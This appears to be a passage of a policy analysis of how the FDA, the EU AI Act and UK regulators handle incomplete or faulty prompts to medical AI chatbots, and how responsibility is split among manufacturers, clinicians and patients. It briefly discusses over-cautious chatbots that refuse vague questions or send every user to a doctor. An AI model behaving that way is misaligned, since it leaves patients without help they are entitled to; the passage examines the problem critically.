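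Arnold & Porter also describe the FDA's concern that a conversation may become more directive as it continues. A man might ask how a knee joint works, then why his own knee hurts when he climbs stairs, and then how many tablets to take. Each question follows naturally from the last, and the tool ends up giving a dose. The FDA would therefore assess conversations along realistic paths instead of rating only the opening exchange. For prompt faults, this means the tool should ask about blood thinners when the subject turns to painkillers, even after ten harmless messages.

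#### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating AI devices before they are sold, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the evaluation of doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, not on every patient she might meet, and then watch her work under supervision. The FDA reasons that a device that accepts any sentence as input needs a similar approach.

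Benchmarking, the equivalent of the examination, means testing the device on many test cases rather than on patients. The FDA would test the final product as the company has configured it, not just the underlying model, so a company would get credit for an intake form or a rule that blocks ibuprofen until the user has answered a question.

Innolitics lists ten elements that a company might have to test. Six of them matter most for the kinds of prompt fault that patients and doctors produce:

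| Prompt fault | Most relevant element | What the FDA would look for | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, and not settling on an answer too early | Omissions that the test writers did not think of |
| False fact | Quantitative and measurement analysis | Unit conversions and implausible values | A wrong value that looks plausible |
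| Minimising or leading framing | Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Timely escalation, and no false reassurance | Leading questions about treatments that are not urgent |
| Ambiguous description | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Stable answers when the same question comes in other words or another order | A message with two possible meanings |
| Error copied from a record | Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | No false confidence about contested or outdated information | An error that nothing in the record contradicts |
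| Question outside the tool's purpose | Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Staying within scope over many turns, without refusing too much | Uses the manufacturer never defined as outside its scope |
| Deliberate deception | Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Resistance to adversarial prompts and emotional manipulation | A believable lie about symptoms |

The remaining elements include clinical knowledge, which covers drug interactions, and communication, which covers health literacy and people's tendency to trust machines too readily. Another covers performance in different groups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy, and the last covers software that plans and carries out tasks.

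This treats user input more specifically than the 2025 draft does. Under the element on information gathering, a tool's failure to ask what else the man takes would count as a weakness. In the study in which physicians reviewed 888 answers, failing to ask for the patient's history was the most common fault. The element on robustness addresses the finding by Gourabathina and colleagues that typos and colourful language changed the advice. The FDA would also count too many refusals as a failure, which discourages defensive designs that turn away anyone who writes unclearly.

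Robustness and information gathering require different tests, and a tool could pass one while failing the other. Suppose a company rewrites "What can I take for a sore knee?" in 500 ways and its tool gives the same sensible answer every time. The tool has proved robust to rephrasing, but none of the 500 versions mentions warfarin. If the tool never asks about warfarin, it will give the same answer to people who take it but don't say so, and for them the answer is dangerous.

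The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the people who mark the answers would be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule when a language model marks the answers. DeLucia and colleagues found that models were little better than chance at spotting answers that left out something important for safety, and independence would not fix that. A checklist of required questions for each task would identify omissions more reliably than a model's general impression.

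The FDA is also interested in shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products, but recognises that public test sets have problems. A model may have seen the questions during training, or nearly all models may score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The questions may also be unrepresentative. This is the most serious problem for prompt faults, because expert-written medical exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them.

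#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in real care, so it proposes a further stage called clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five increasingly rigorous forms of it and notes that the FDA would not always require the most rigorous one. The forms differ in who writes the input and whether that person can respond to the tool. These differences largely determine what each form could reveal about the warfarin case.

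| Form | Who supplies the input | Can that person answer a follow-up question? | Would it reveal the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Real patients, in the past | No | Only if a record of their medicines is attached |
| Shadow deployment, where the tool runs but its output stays out of care | Real patients, now | No, if they never see the output | Only if a record is attached |
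| Standardised patients | Trained actors | Yes | Yes, if the script tells them to hold the fact back |
| Clinicians judging real cases | Real patients | Depends on how the cases arose | Only if the clinicians know more than the tool did |
| Prospective study | Real patients using the tool | Yes | Yes, if researchers check the facts independently |

Retrospective evaluation is attractive because it uses real inputs, but people write differently to different readers. A patient may leave warfarin out of a message to her own doctor because her doctor prescribed it. If a company tests a chatbot on that message, the test includes an omission that was harmless in its original setting. The test is still useful, since patients may leave out the same details when writing to a chatbot that they assume can see their records.

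Medical schools have long used trained actors to examine students, and an actor testing a clinical AI tool can follow an instruction such as "mention the warfarin only if asked". This tests whether the tool asks about blood thinners but not whether patients would understand the question, because the actor knows that warfarin is a blood thinner and a patient who calls his tablets "heart pills" may not. A company might therefore learn more from untrained members of the public, like those in the Oxford trial, than from actors.

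For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The comparison is fair only if the clinicians receive the same input as the tool and may respond as they would in practice. If a patient asked about a sore knee without giving any other details, a good clinician would probably ask something before recommending a drug. A study that forces the panel to answer immediately will set a standard that would be unacceptable in a clinic.

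#### Moving evidence to after the sale

The FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift in the inputs. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that studies before sale test one frozen version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells development and regulatory services to such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about frozen versions is a good one.

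Monitoring could work well for prompt faults that leave a trace in the transcript, such as a weight of 36 kg for a four-year-old, but an omitted medicine leaves no trace. At the invented rate of one dangerous painkiller answer in 500, clinicians who read 1,000 conversations would read about two such cases, but each would look like an ordinary question about a knee followed by ordinary advice. They could still see whenever the tool recommended ibuprofen without asking about blood thinners, so monitoring should score the missing question and not wait for evidence of harm.

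The remaining objection is that the first patients would be exposed to errors that a modest test could have found. A test with 15 people on warfarin costs far less than a clinical trial and would have a 96% chance of revealing the original version of this fault. There is a reasonable case for waiting until after sale to look for rare failures, but not common ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but its heaviest duties, which fall on "high-risk" systems, do not yet apply to AI in products such as medical devices. Amendments in 2026 postponed the start date for these products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to control use errors and foreseeable misuse.

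In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the AI Act and device law fit together. A device is high-risk under the AI Act if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and device law also requires a notified body to assess it. That excludes most devices in the lowest class. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least one class higher, so a chatbot that its manufacturer sells for choosing painkillers would normally be high-risk.

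The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". ISO 14971 mentions only human behaviour. The addition matters now that people ask one AI assistant to deal with another. If a man's personal assistant summarises his symptoms for a clinical chatbot and leaves out his warfarin as irrelevant, the manufacturer still has to consider that omission if it was reasonably foreseeable, even though no person made it.

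Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider, usually the manufacturer in the case of a device, must identify risks from the intended use and evaluate those that may arise under foreseeable misuse. The man who asks about his knee is using a pain chatbot for its intended purpose, so his omission comes under the first duty. Asking an insulin app about a mole comes under the second. Risk controls follow the same order as in device law. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set beforehand. It may combine all this with the risk management it already does under device law.

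Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals with input most directly. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. A false fact or a contradiction between a patient's message and his record fits this wording well. An omission fits less well, because a short, accurate message contains no error or inconsistency. The provider would have to rely on Article 9 to cover omissions.

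Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These measures all depend on the overseer being able to notice a bad output. A doctor who pasted in a letter with a wrong allergy list will check the chatbot's advice against the same list and find that they agree. Oversight therefore protects against the model's mistakes much better than against mistakes in what the overseer entered.

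The gap is larger for patients at home. The Act directs instructions, training and much of the oversight to "deployers" such as hospitals, a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. When someone uses a symptom checker on his own phone, there may be no deployer to train and no professional to oversee the answer. The provider's duties under Articles 9 and 15 still apply, so for these users the Act relies almost entirely on product design.

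### The UK's work on hallucination

The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and the regulator explore how to test and monitor AI devices before general rules exist. Part of this work concerns hallucination. The results can inform later guidance but do not bind manufacturers.

Hallucination and prompt faults overlap only partly. When Omar and colleagues planted a made-up laboratory test in a case, the models elaborated on it, and a test for hallucination could have caught that error. But a checker that compared the advice to take ibuprofen with medical references would find no false statement, because ibuprofen does relieve knee pain. A company needs a separate test for advice that is true in general but wrong for the person who asked.

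The two tests should also use the same inputs. Onitiu and colleagues noted a link between sparse prompts and fabrication, so a company that measures hallucination only on complete, well-written prompts may underestimate the rate in use.

### How the approaches compare with human factors validation

| | Who or what is tested | Who writes the inputs | What counts as failure | Who must fix it | Does it bind? |
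|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors validation | Representative users with the finished device | The users | A use error that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could reduce | Manufacturer | The FDA's guidance does not; EU law requires manufacturers to reduce use-error risks |
| FDA draft, 2025: performance validation | The model, or the user with the model | Mostly clinical measurements and records | Missing a performance goal set in advance | Manufacturer | No |
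| FDA draft, 2025: usability evaluation | Users with the device | The users | Users cannot find, understand or apply information | Manufacturer | No |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026: benchmarking | The finished device, without patients | Whoever builds the benchmark | Missing a threshold set in advance, including by refusing too often | Manufacturer | No, and it is not yet a proposal |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026: clinical confirmation | The device, with or without people responding to it | Patients or actors | Falling short of a standard such as a panel of clinicians | Manufacturer | No, and it is not yet a proposal |
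| EU AI Act | The AI system; tests in real-world conditions are optional | Not specified | Missing metrics and thresholds set in advance | Provider, with some measures for deployers | Yes, for high-risk devices from August 2028 |

These approaches largely agree on who is responsible for fixing problems. None expects patients to do it by writing better prompts, although the EU AI Act gives hospitals some duties of their own. The approaches differ much more in who writes the inputs. Only human factors validation always has real users try the finished product and decide for themselves what to type. The FDA's draft usability evaluation can do this too, but the agency wrote it mainly to check whether people understand the information the device gives them.

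AI guidance would therefore let a company collect extensive evidence without ever observing a patient naturally leave out information. The company could pass a benchmark in which test writers withheld the facts they thought patients would withhold, then confirm the result with actors who followed the same assumptions. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers volunteered more information than real people did. A benchmark with the same bias would be least demanding on omissions, the failure it was meant to measure.

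Thresholds are another difference. If a company sets a pass mark of 95% for safe painkiller advice, a tool can pass while endangering one user in twenty. In human factors validation, if even one participant fails to mention that he takes warfarin and the tool recommends ibuprofen, the company must find the cause and ask whether the design could have prevented it. For critical tasks, a company that meets its threshold should still investigate the remaining failures, because many of them may have the same simple fix.

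Human factors validation has its own gaps, and the 2026 paper covers several. A benchmark can repeat a message and hundreds of rewordings far more often than 15 people could. Because a human factors test concentrates on serious harm, it may overlook excessive caution. A chatbot that sent every participant with a sore knee to an emergency department would cause few use errors of the kind the test is meant to detect, but this would be a failure of escalation under the FDA's discussion paper.

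A company could combine the two methods by adding the messages from its human factors tests to its benchmark. The omissions would then come from real users, and the company could measure over many runs how often the tool handled them safely. The FDA's 2025 draft would support this if the company treated the participants' wording as a foreseeable change in input data. Nothing in the agency's description of the 2026 paper prevents it, but none of the approaches requires it.

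Even this combination would miss errors copied from medical records. In a usability test, the doctor works with a record the company has prepared, and a benchmark compares the tool's answer with the same facts the tool received. To test for a wrong allergy list, the company has to plant one, keep the correct list for marking, and see whether the doctor or the tool notices.

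## Tools whose makers say they are not for clinical use

The duties to keep a risk file, test with real users and plan for foreseeable misuse apply only to medical devices. Many people with a sore knee ask a general chatbot, whose maker says it is not for medical decisions. If regulators accept that statement, device law does not require the maker to consider the risk to a user who takes warfarin.

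### How US law decides what a product is for

The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that officials can infer the intent from evidence and need not take the company's word for it. That evidence can include advertising, the product's design, the circumstances of its sale, and the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised.

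When the FDA revised its rule on intended use, a commenter argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency rejected this in the Federal Register (2021) because a company could then escape regulation by omitting claims or making false ones. It cited a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic drugs as incense labelled "not for human consumption", and a maker of latex gloves that denied any medical purpose although its only customer bought them solely for medical use. Courts sided with the government in both cases. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The majority left it open in a 2000 tobacco case, while four dissenting justices observed that the statute says "intended", not "claimed".

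These precedents only partly fit chatbots. The shop's disclaimer was a sham, and the gloves had no non-medical buyers, whereas a general chatbot also writes code and plans holidays. Health accounted for only 5% to 12% of the ChatGPT histories that users in four countries donated to researchers. The FDA accepts that claims may matter more for a product such as honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. A chatbot company could argue that its product is more like honey than a drug.

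Under the rule, the FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use for an authorised device solely because the company knows that health professionals use it that way. In a note, the FDA added that this protection does not cover products that nobody yet sells legally as medical products. UpDoc's maker could therefore rely on it if doctors began using the insulin app for something else, but the maker of a general chatbot could not.

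### The exemption for software that advises clinicians

Some software with an openly medical purpose is not a device. In 2016, Congress exempted certain "clinical decision support" software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Here is how the criteria would apply to two versions of a tool that suggests painkillers.

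| Criterion | Version for doctors | Version for patients |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Met if it handles only text | Met if it handles only text |
| It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines | Met | Met |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Met if it offers options and leaves the choice to the doctor | Not met |
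| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Met if it explains its reasons and sources and the decision is not urgent | Not met, because no professional is involved |

The FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the full device rules for some low-risk products.

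The fourth criterion bears on incomplete prompts. The FDA recommends that the software identify, in plain language, the information it needs and show the doctor what is unknown, including missing or unexpected input. In the FDA's example of a tool for advanced kidney disease, the output indicates whether anything expected from the patient's record was missing. A painkiller tool that displays "no medication list found" therefore has a better claim to the exemption than one that treats a missing list as meaning the patient takes nothing, without alerting the doctor. But the company judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, and nobody has to check before the tool goes on sale.

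At a public event in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a product built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This is difficult because a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Links to guideline passages that the doctor can open would be better evidence. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the criterion, which is part of showing that their product is not a device, but it had no specific advice on which tests.

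### The revision of January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The criteria are in the statute and did not change. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written.

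The main change is that the FDA will not enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every criterion except the third, which it still fails. The agency also moved urgency out of the third criterion, so it now counts only under the fourth. A tool that scores a patient's future risk of heart trouble can qualify for this leniency, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours cannot.

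The FDA's leniency depends on complete information. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The example does not mention allergies, and without that information neither the company nor the software can establish that the antibiotic is the only appropriate choice, or even that it is safe. The FDA expects the doctor to consider the recommendation before acting on it, but this helps only if the doctor notices what information is missing.

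FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in January that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do that without FDA regulation, subject to one stipulation, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. A chatbot company could easily read that as permission, but under the stricter written guidance, software that makes a recommendation to a patient is still a device.

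### The EU and UK tests

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption, so software that supports a doctor's decisions about individual patients is normally a device. It is harder to determine whether a product has a medical purpose in the first place. Under the Medical Device Regulation, that depends on what the manufacturer says in the label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use a similar definition, and neither definition mentions how customers actually use the product.

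A disclaimer may therefore count for more in Europe than in the United States, although a company that advertises a symptom checker cannot use small print to override the advertisement. The duty to control foreseeable misuse applies only once a product qualifies as a device. Onitiu and colleagues propose beginning with what a model can do, but even their proposal concerns models that a company has adapted to a medical task, so it would not cover a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose.

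*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions, despite accompanying statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions.

### Forty million people a day

The makers of these chatbots have evidence that people use them for health questions. More than 40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health information every day, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. Suppose one in a thousand of them asks about a painkiller and one answer in 500 is dangerous, as in the invented warfarin figures. That would be 80 dangerous answers a day from a product with no risk file under device law.

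In its 2026 list of health technology hazards, ECRI ranked chatbot misuse above sudden loss of access to hospital computer systems and falsified medical products. ECRI's reasons were that chatbots are neither regulated as devices nor validated for health care, and that they give confident answers even when those answers are unreliable. In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot wrongly said that a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of the body during electrical surgery, could go over a patient's shoulder blade. Following that advice could have caused burns.

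That question was clear, so the model, not the prompt, caused the bad answer. ECRI's ranking is a judgement about priorities, not a count of injuries, and is based on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own testing. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested common general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. An ECRI officer remarked that the year's top hazard was not even a medical device.

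In its announcement, ECRI advises users to learn the tools' limits and check answers with a knowledgeable source, and advises hospitals to train staff and audit the tools. This is sensible advice for people who cannot change the design. But it relies on the man with the sore knee to check an answer he has no reason to doubt, which is the weakest kind of control.

The health products are closer to clinical use. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, and that both let people connect their medical records. OpenAI offers its product to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments. It says on its website that the product supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

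A company that openly sells a pain adviser therefore takes on all the duties of a medical device maker, while one that answers the same question through a general chatbot may take on none. A lawyer at Honigman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. In 2024 Dexcom began using generative AI to give personal wellness advice to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said it needed no submission to the FDA.

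### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

A company might try to make its disclaimer true by instructing the model not to act like a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave two popular language models a range of clinical scenarios and told them to keep to the FDA's criteria for decision support that is exempt from device regulation. Both models still readily gave device-like advice.

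The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) described this output as violating FDA requirements. The published abstract drops that wording and says the results suggest a need for regulation if companies formally deploy such models for clinical use. The published wording is more accurate, since a product's legal status depends on its intended use, and one piece of advice does not turn a general chatbot into a device.

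The models the preprint tested are now old. It also predates the 2026 revision of the standard, so the FDA might now overlook some single recommendations that would have counted as device-like then. Urgent advice would still fail the fourth criterion. Newer models may follow hidden instructions better, but a company that relies on one to stay outside device law should test whether it works. If the company knows that the instruction fails, its claim that it never intended to give medical advice becomes harder to believe.

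### Should foreseeable use count?

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) makes the case for counting foreseeable user error by applying the US rule on intended use to ChatGPT Health. People will use the product to avoid the cost and delay of seeing a doctor, and OpenAI knows that users bring it health questions. The paper argues that leaving out safeguards against such use is a design choice, and that design is evidence of intent. The product's intended use would then include diagnosis from symptoms, whatever its website says.

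A missing safeguard is weak evidence that a company intends its tool for clinical use. Email programs have no safeguard against medical questions either, and nobody concludes that their makers intend them for clinical use. The company's knowledge of how people actually use the tool is better evidence, and the US rule already allows the FDA to consider it. This side is therefore asking mostly for enforcement of an existing rule in the United States, but it would probably need a change in the law in the EU and UK.

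Opponents worry that regulation would extend too far if foreseeable use were enough to make a product a medical device. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists electronic medical textbooks, first-aid encyclopaedias, apps that identify a pill from its shape and colour, and apps that turn a phone into a magnifying glass. Publishers know that readers diagnose themselves from medical books, so a publisher might have to run human factors tests on a textbook.

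Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators target particular uses of AI and their effects, rather than general-purpose models themselves. One such model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow.

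#### The textbook

Every reader of a textbook sees the same page and has to decide whether it applies to them. Similarly, the FDA does not regulate textbooks as medical devices because they are for reference and do not assess a specific patient. A chatbot that takes a man's age and symptoms and names a drug is assessing a specific patient.

Foreseeable use could therefore count only for products that take in a person's details and return advice about that person. This limit would exclude textbooks, magnifiers and search engines that only list links. It would also exclude a spreadsheet in which a nurse builds her own dose calculator, because the nurse supplies the medical knowledge. The rules would cover a search engine that writes its own answer to "I'm 70, what can I take for my knee?", which seems right because its user faces the same danger as the chatbot's user.

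#### The health section

If a general chatbot adds a section called Health that reads medical records, the objection about general software is much weaker, because the company has built something specifically for health questions. The name may also matter, since in 2021 the FDA gave "CardioCalm" as an example of a product name that could be evidence of intended use.

The company can still point to the FDA's list. Helping someone prepare for an appointment resembles the listed apps that help patients ask their doctors suitable questions. Explaining test results is more doubtful, because the list covers general background information about a laboratory test but not software meant to interpret the results. An explanation of what a potassium test measures is background information, but telling a woman that her potassium is high enough to call a doctor today interprets her result and makes a recommendation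 to a patient. That function looks like a device under the FDA's criteria, although the agency has not said so about any such product.

Applying the rules only to the health section, however, would give companies a perverse incentive to remove it. Access to records makes the product look more medical, but it is also one of the best ways to discover that the man takes warfarin. A company could avoid the rules by answering the same questions in its ordinary chat, without a medication list. Counting known use would remove this incentive, because the rules would cover the ordinary chat too.

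If a general chatbot were fully regulated as a device, the simplest way for its maker to comply would be to refuse all personal health questions, and some of the 40 million people who ask each day have no easy access to a doctor. In the United States, the FDA could take a narrower approach because it already separates device functions from other functions within one product. It could regulate personal treatment advice and leave other functions, such as writing poems, unregulated. This would also follow the recommendation by Wang and colleagues to regulate uses.

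A chatbot's functions share one model and one text box, so no screen marks where the medical part begins. The boundary would have to lie in the conversation, at the point where the chatbot is about to recommend something for a particular person. For example, a rule could stop it from recommending ibuprofen until the user has answered a question about blood thinners. The maker of a general chatbot could add this rule without waiting for a regulator, and it would protect users who never open a separate health section.

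## Dividing responsibility among manufacturer, clinician and patient

Suppose the man on warfarin takes the ibuprofen and bleeds. A rule in the chatbot could have withheld the recommendation. He could have mentioned his tablets, and if he bought the ibuprofen at a pharmacy counter, the pharmacist could have asked what else he takes. His failure to mention the warfarin was foreseeable, but that does not settle which of them should have had to prevent the bleed.

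Courts can split the cost of an injury, but several parties can each have a full duty to prevent harm. Even if the manufacturer has to make its chatbot ask about blood thinners, the pharmacist still has to ask.

### Why the manufacturer is the obvious choice

The man asks the chatbot about his knee once. If he doesn't mention his warfarin and nothing happens, he learns nothing, and even if he bleeds, he may not connect it with his question. His doctor sees one bleed. In the invented figures used earlier, users of the manufacturer's chatbot make the same omission 5,000 times a year, so only the manufacturer can notice a pattern.

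The manufacturer controls the design, and one change to it protects every user. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a million users each spent 30 seconds a year reading advice on what to include in a question, the total would be about 8,300 hours, and many people on warfarin would still not mention the drug because they think of it as a heart pill. A question that names blood-thinning tablets and takes five seconds to answer would take the same users about 1,400 hours.

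Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

A manufacturer has an incomplete view of its users, because a transcript does not show what a user left out. A company that deletes conversations to protect privacy sees even less. Many manufacturers also rent their model from another developer and cannot inspect it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's discussion paper describes a file that could support premarket review of devices built on a model. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any device use, and the device's sponsor would still have to show that the device was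 safe and effective, even if it could not inspect the model. Leaving that duty with the sponsor seems right, because the model's developer may not know that a customer is building a pain adviser.

### The case against, and the replies

Clinicians train for years to take a history and question what they read, so a manufacturer might reasonably leave both jobs to them when they have the missing fact or can get it by asking. This works less well when the mistake is in the record, because the doctor then checks the chatbot's advice against the same wrong record. Siden and colleagues found that doctors also trim cases on purpose to help the software, and training in history-taking doesn't correct a false idea of how a chatbot works. Clinicians do have duties of their own, but their training doesn't show that the manufacturer has none, and the argument doesn't apply when the user is a patient.

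#### Careless users

If the tool catches mistakes, people may stop guarding against them. The best-known argument of this kind is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Later research on seat belts mostly found a much smaller effect or none.

The worry hardly applies to the man with the sore knee. He does not mention that he takes warfarin because he does not know that it matters, not because he trusts the chatbot to ask.

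For professionals the worry is serious. Suppose a pharmacist working alone forgets to ask one customer in ten about blood thinners. She then gets a tool that checks for interactions and spots the warfarin 70% of the time, and she starts to rely on it, so that she forgets to ask half her customers. The share of customers on warfarin whom neither of them catches is

0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

which is worse than the 10% she missed without the tool. If the tool caught 95%, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, and her carelessness would no longer matter much. These numbers are invented, but they show that a weak safeguard can do more harm than none when the people around it relax. The manufacturer should therefore make the safeguard reliable, or make its gaps obvious. A line on the screen such as "Checked against the six medicines you entered; none is a blood thinner" tells the pharmacist what remains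 for her to do.

A pharmacist who has learned that the tool asks about blood thinners may assume that it also asks about kidney disease, and become careless about facts the tool never checks. This is a reason for the tool to list what it has not checked.

#### Inputs without limit

The FDA accepts that nobody can test every sentence a patient might type. But the manufacturer's duty can apply to the dangerous answer instead of the prompt, because the facts that make ibuprofen dangerous for a patient stay the same however the patient words the question.

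Some misunderstandings will remain that nobody could have expected, and a duty to take reasonable steps does not cover them. For example, a patient may know his warfarin by a foreign brand name, or by the colour of the tablet, and misunderstand a question that most people would follow. If he is injured as a result and has no claim against anyone, he will bear the loss himself.

#### Cost and delay

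The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers, model developers and health systems among other businesses, warned the FDA that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It argued, plausibly, that if a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to a large difference in regulatory burden, companies will design their devices to avoid the heavier burden instead of to reduce risk.

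The cost of the duty depends on how far it extends. Suppose a company spends $30,000 to test one critical task with real users. Testing twenty tasks would cost $600,000, which a start-up might raise. Testing four hundred would cost $12 million, and the tool would probably never be released. Many of its would-be users would then ask a general chatbot with no risk file instead of seeing a pharmacist. This is a good argument against a duty that covers every conceivable fault, but a poor one against requiring a question about blood thinners.

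Obstacles other than safety duties also keep tools from patients. AdvaMed (2026), the American device makers' trade association, complained to another federal health agency in February that outdated Medicare laws and regulations create unnecessary barriers to AI software.

#### Over-caution

A manufacturer that is liable for every bad reply to a bad prompt may make its tool refuse vague questions or send everyone to a doctor. Both responses harm patients, but liability encourages them because patients injured by a bad reply can sue, while those who give up on the chatbot and live with their pain usually have no claim. Regulators, unlike courts, can correct for this by counting refusals and needless referrals as failures. The Chamber proposed something similar when it asked the FDA to weigh, in its risk criteria, the harm from sending people for care they don't need as well as the harm from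 failing to send people who do.

### Lay and professional users

These arguments have different force for patients and clinicians, mainly because the two differ in what they know and in who checks the answer.

| | Patient at home | Clinician at work |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which facts matter | Often not | Usually, within his or her own field |
| Can judge the answer | Rarely | Often, if the tool shows its reasons |
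| Checked by anyone else | Usually nobody | Sometimes a colleague or a second system |
| Has a professional duty of care | No | Yes |
| Should have to | Answer plain questions honestly | Supply the facts he or she holds, ask for those that are missing, and judge the advice |
| The manufacturer should have to | Work out which facts are missing, and get them or hold back the dangerous advice | Accept information in safe form, show what is missing, and give its reasons |

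When the user is a patient, the manufacturer should bear nearly all the responsibility, because nobody else in the conversation knows what a safe answer requires. The patient's share begins when the tool asks a question he can understand. If it asks whether he takes warfarin, also sold as Coumadin, and he falsely types "no" to get to the answer, the manufacturer has done most of what anyone could expect of it.

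The Chamber disagrees in part. It urged the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier merely because patients use it, and to look instead at what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sound, but it helps only tools of the first kind. When a chatbot tells a man which painkiller to take tonight, no qualified person reviews the answer before he takes the drug, so by the Chamber's own test the chatbot is among the riskier tools.

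Whether a user is effectively lay or professional also depends on the subject. Someone who has lived with haemophilia for forty years may know more about bleeding than a junior doctor, and a psychiatrist who asks about a child's antibiotic is nearly a lay user. A manufacturer cannot tell from a job title how much a user knows, so it is safer to assume less knowledge when the potential harm is severe.

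*Artificial Intelligence and Medicine (Part 2)*, an early 2024 article from the American malpractice insurer COPIC, told doctors that they remain responsible for the practice of medicine and that an AI tool does not necessarily reduce their exposure to liability. It also foresaw claims against vendors "when product defects are not apparent or foreseeable", and against organisations that chose, configured or maintained a system carelessly or trained its users badly.

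Doctors increasingly know that chatbots answer badly when facts are missing, and COPIC's wording about defects could make doctors responsible for a known weakness. But the manufacturer knows about the weakness at least as well, and under device regulation that knowledge creates a duty to design against it. Both can be responsible at once. If a tool never asks about allergies, a doctor who knows this should check them, and a manufacturer that knows doctors forget to check should make the tool ask.

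### What the interested parties told the FDA

The comment period on the FDA's discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. The positions in the comments differ roughly according to who would have to do the work.

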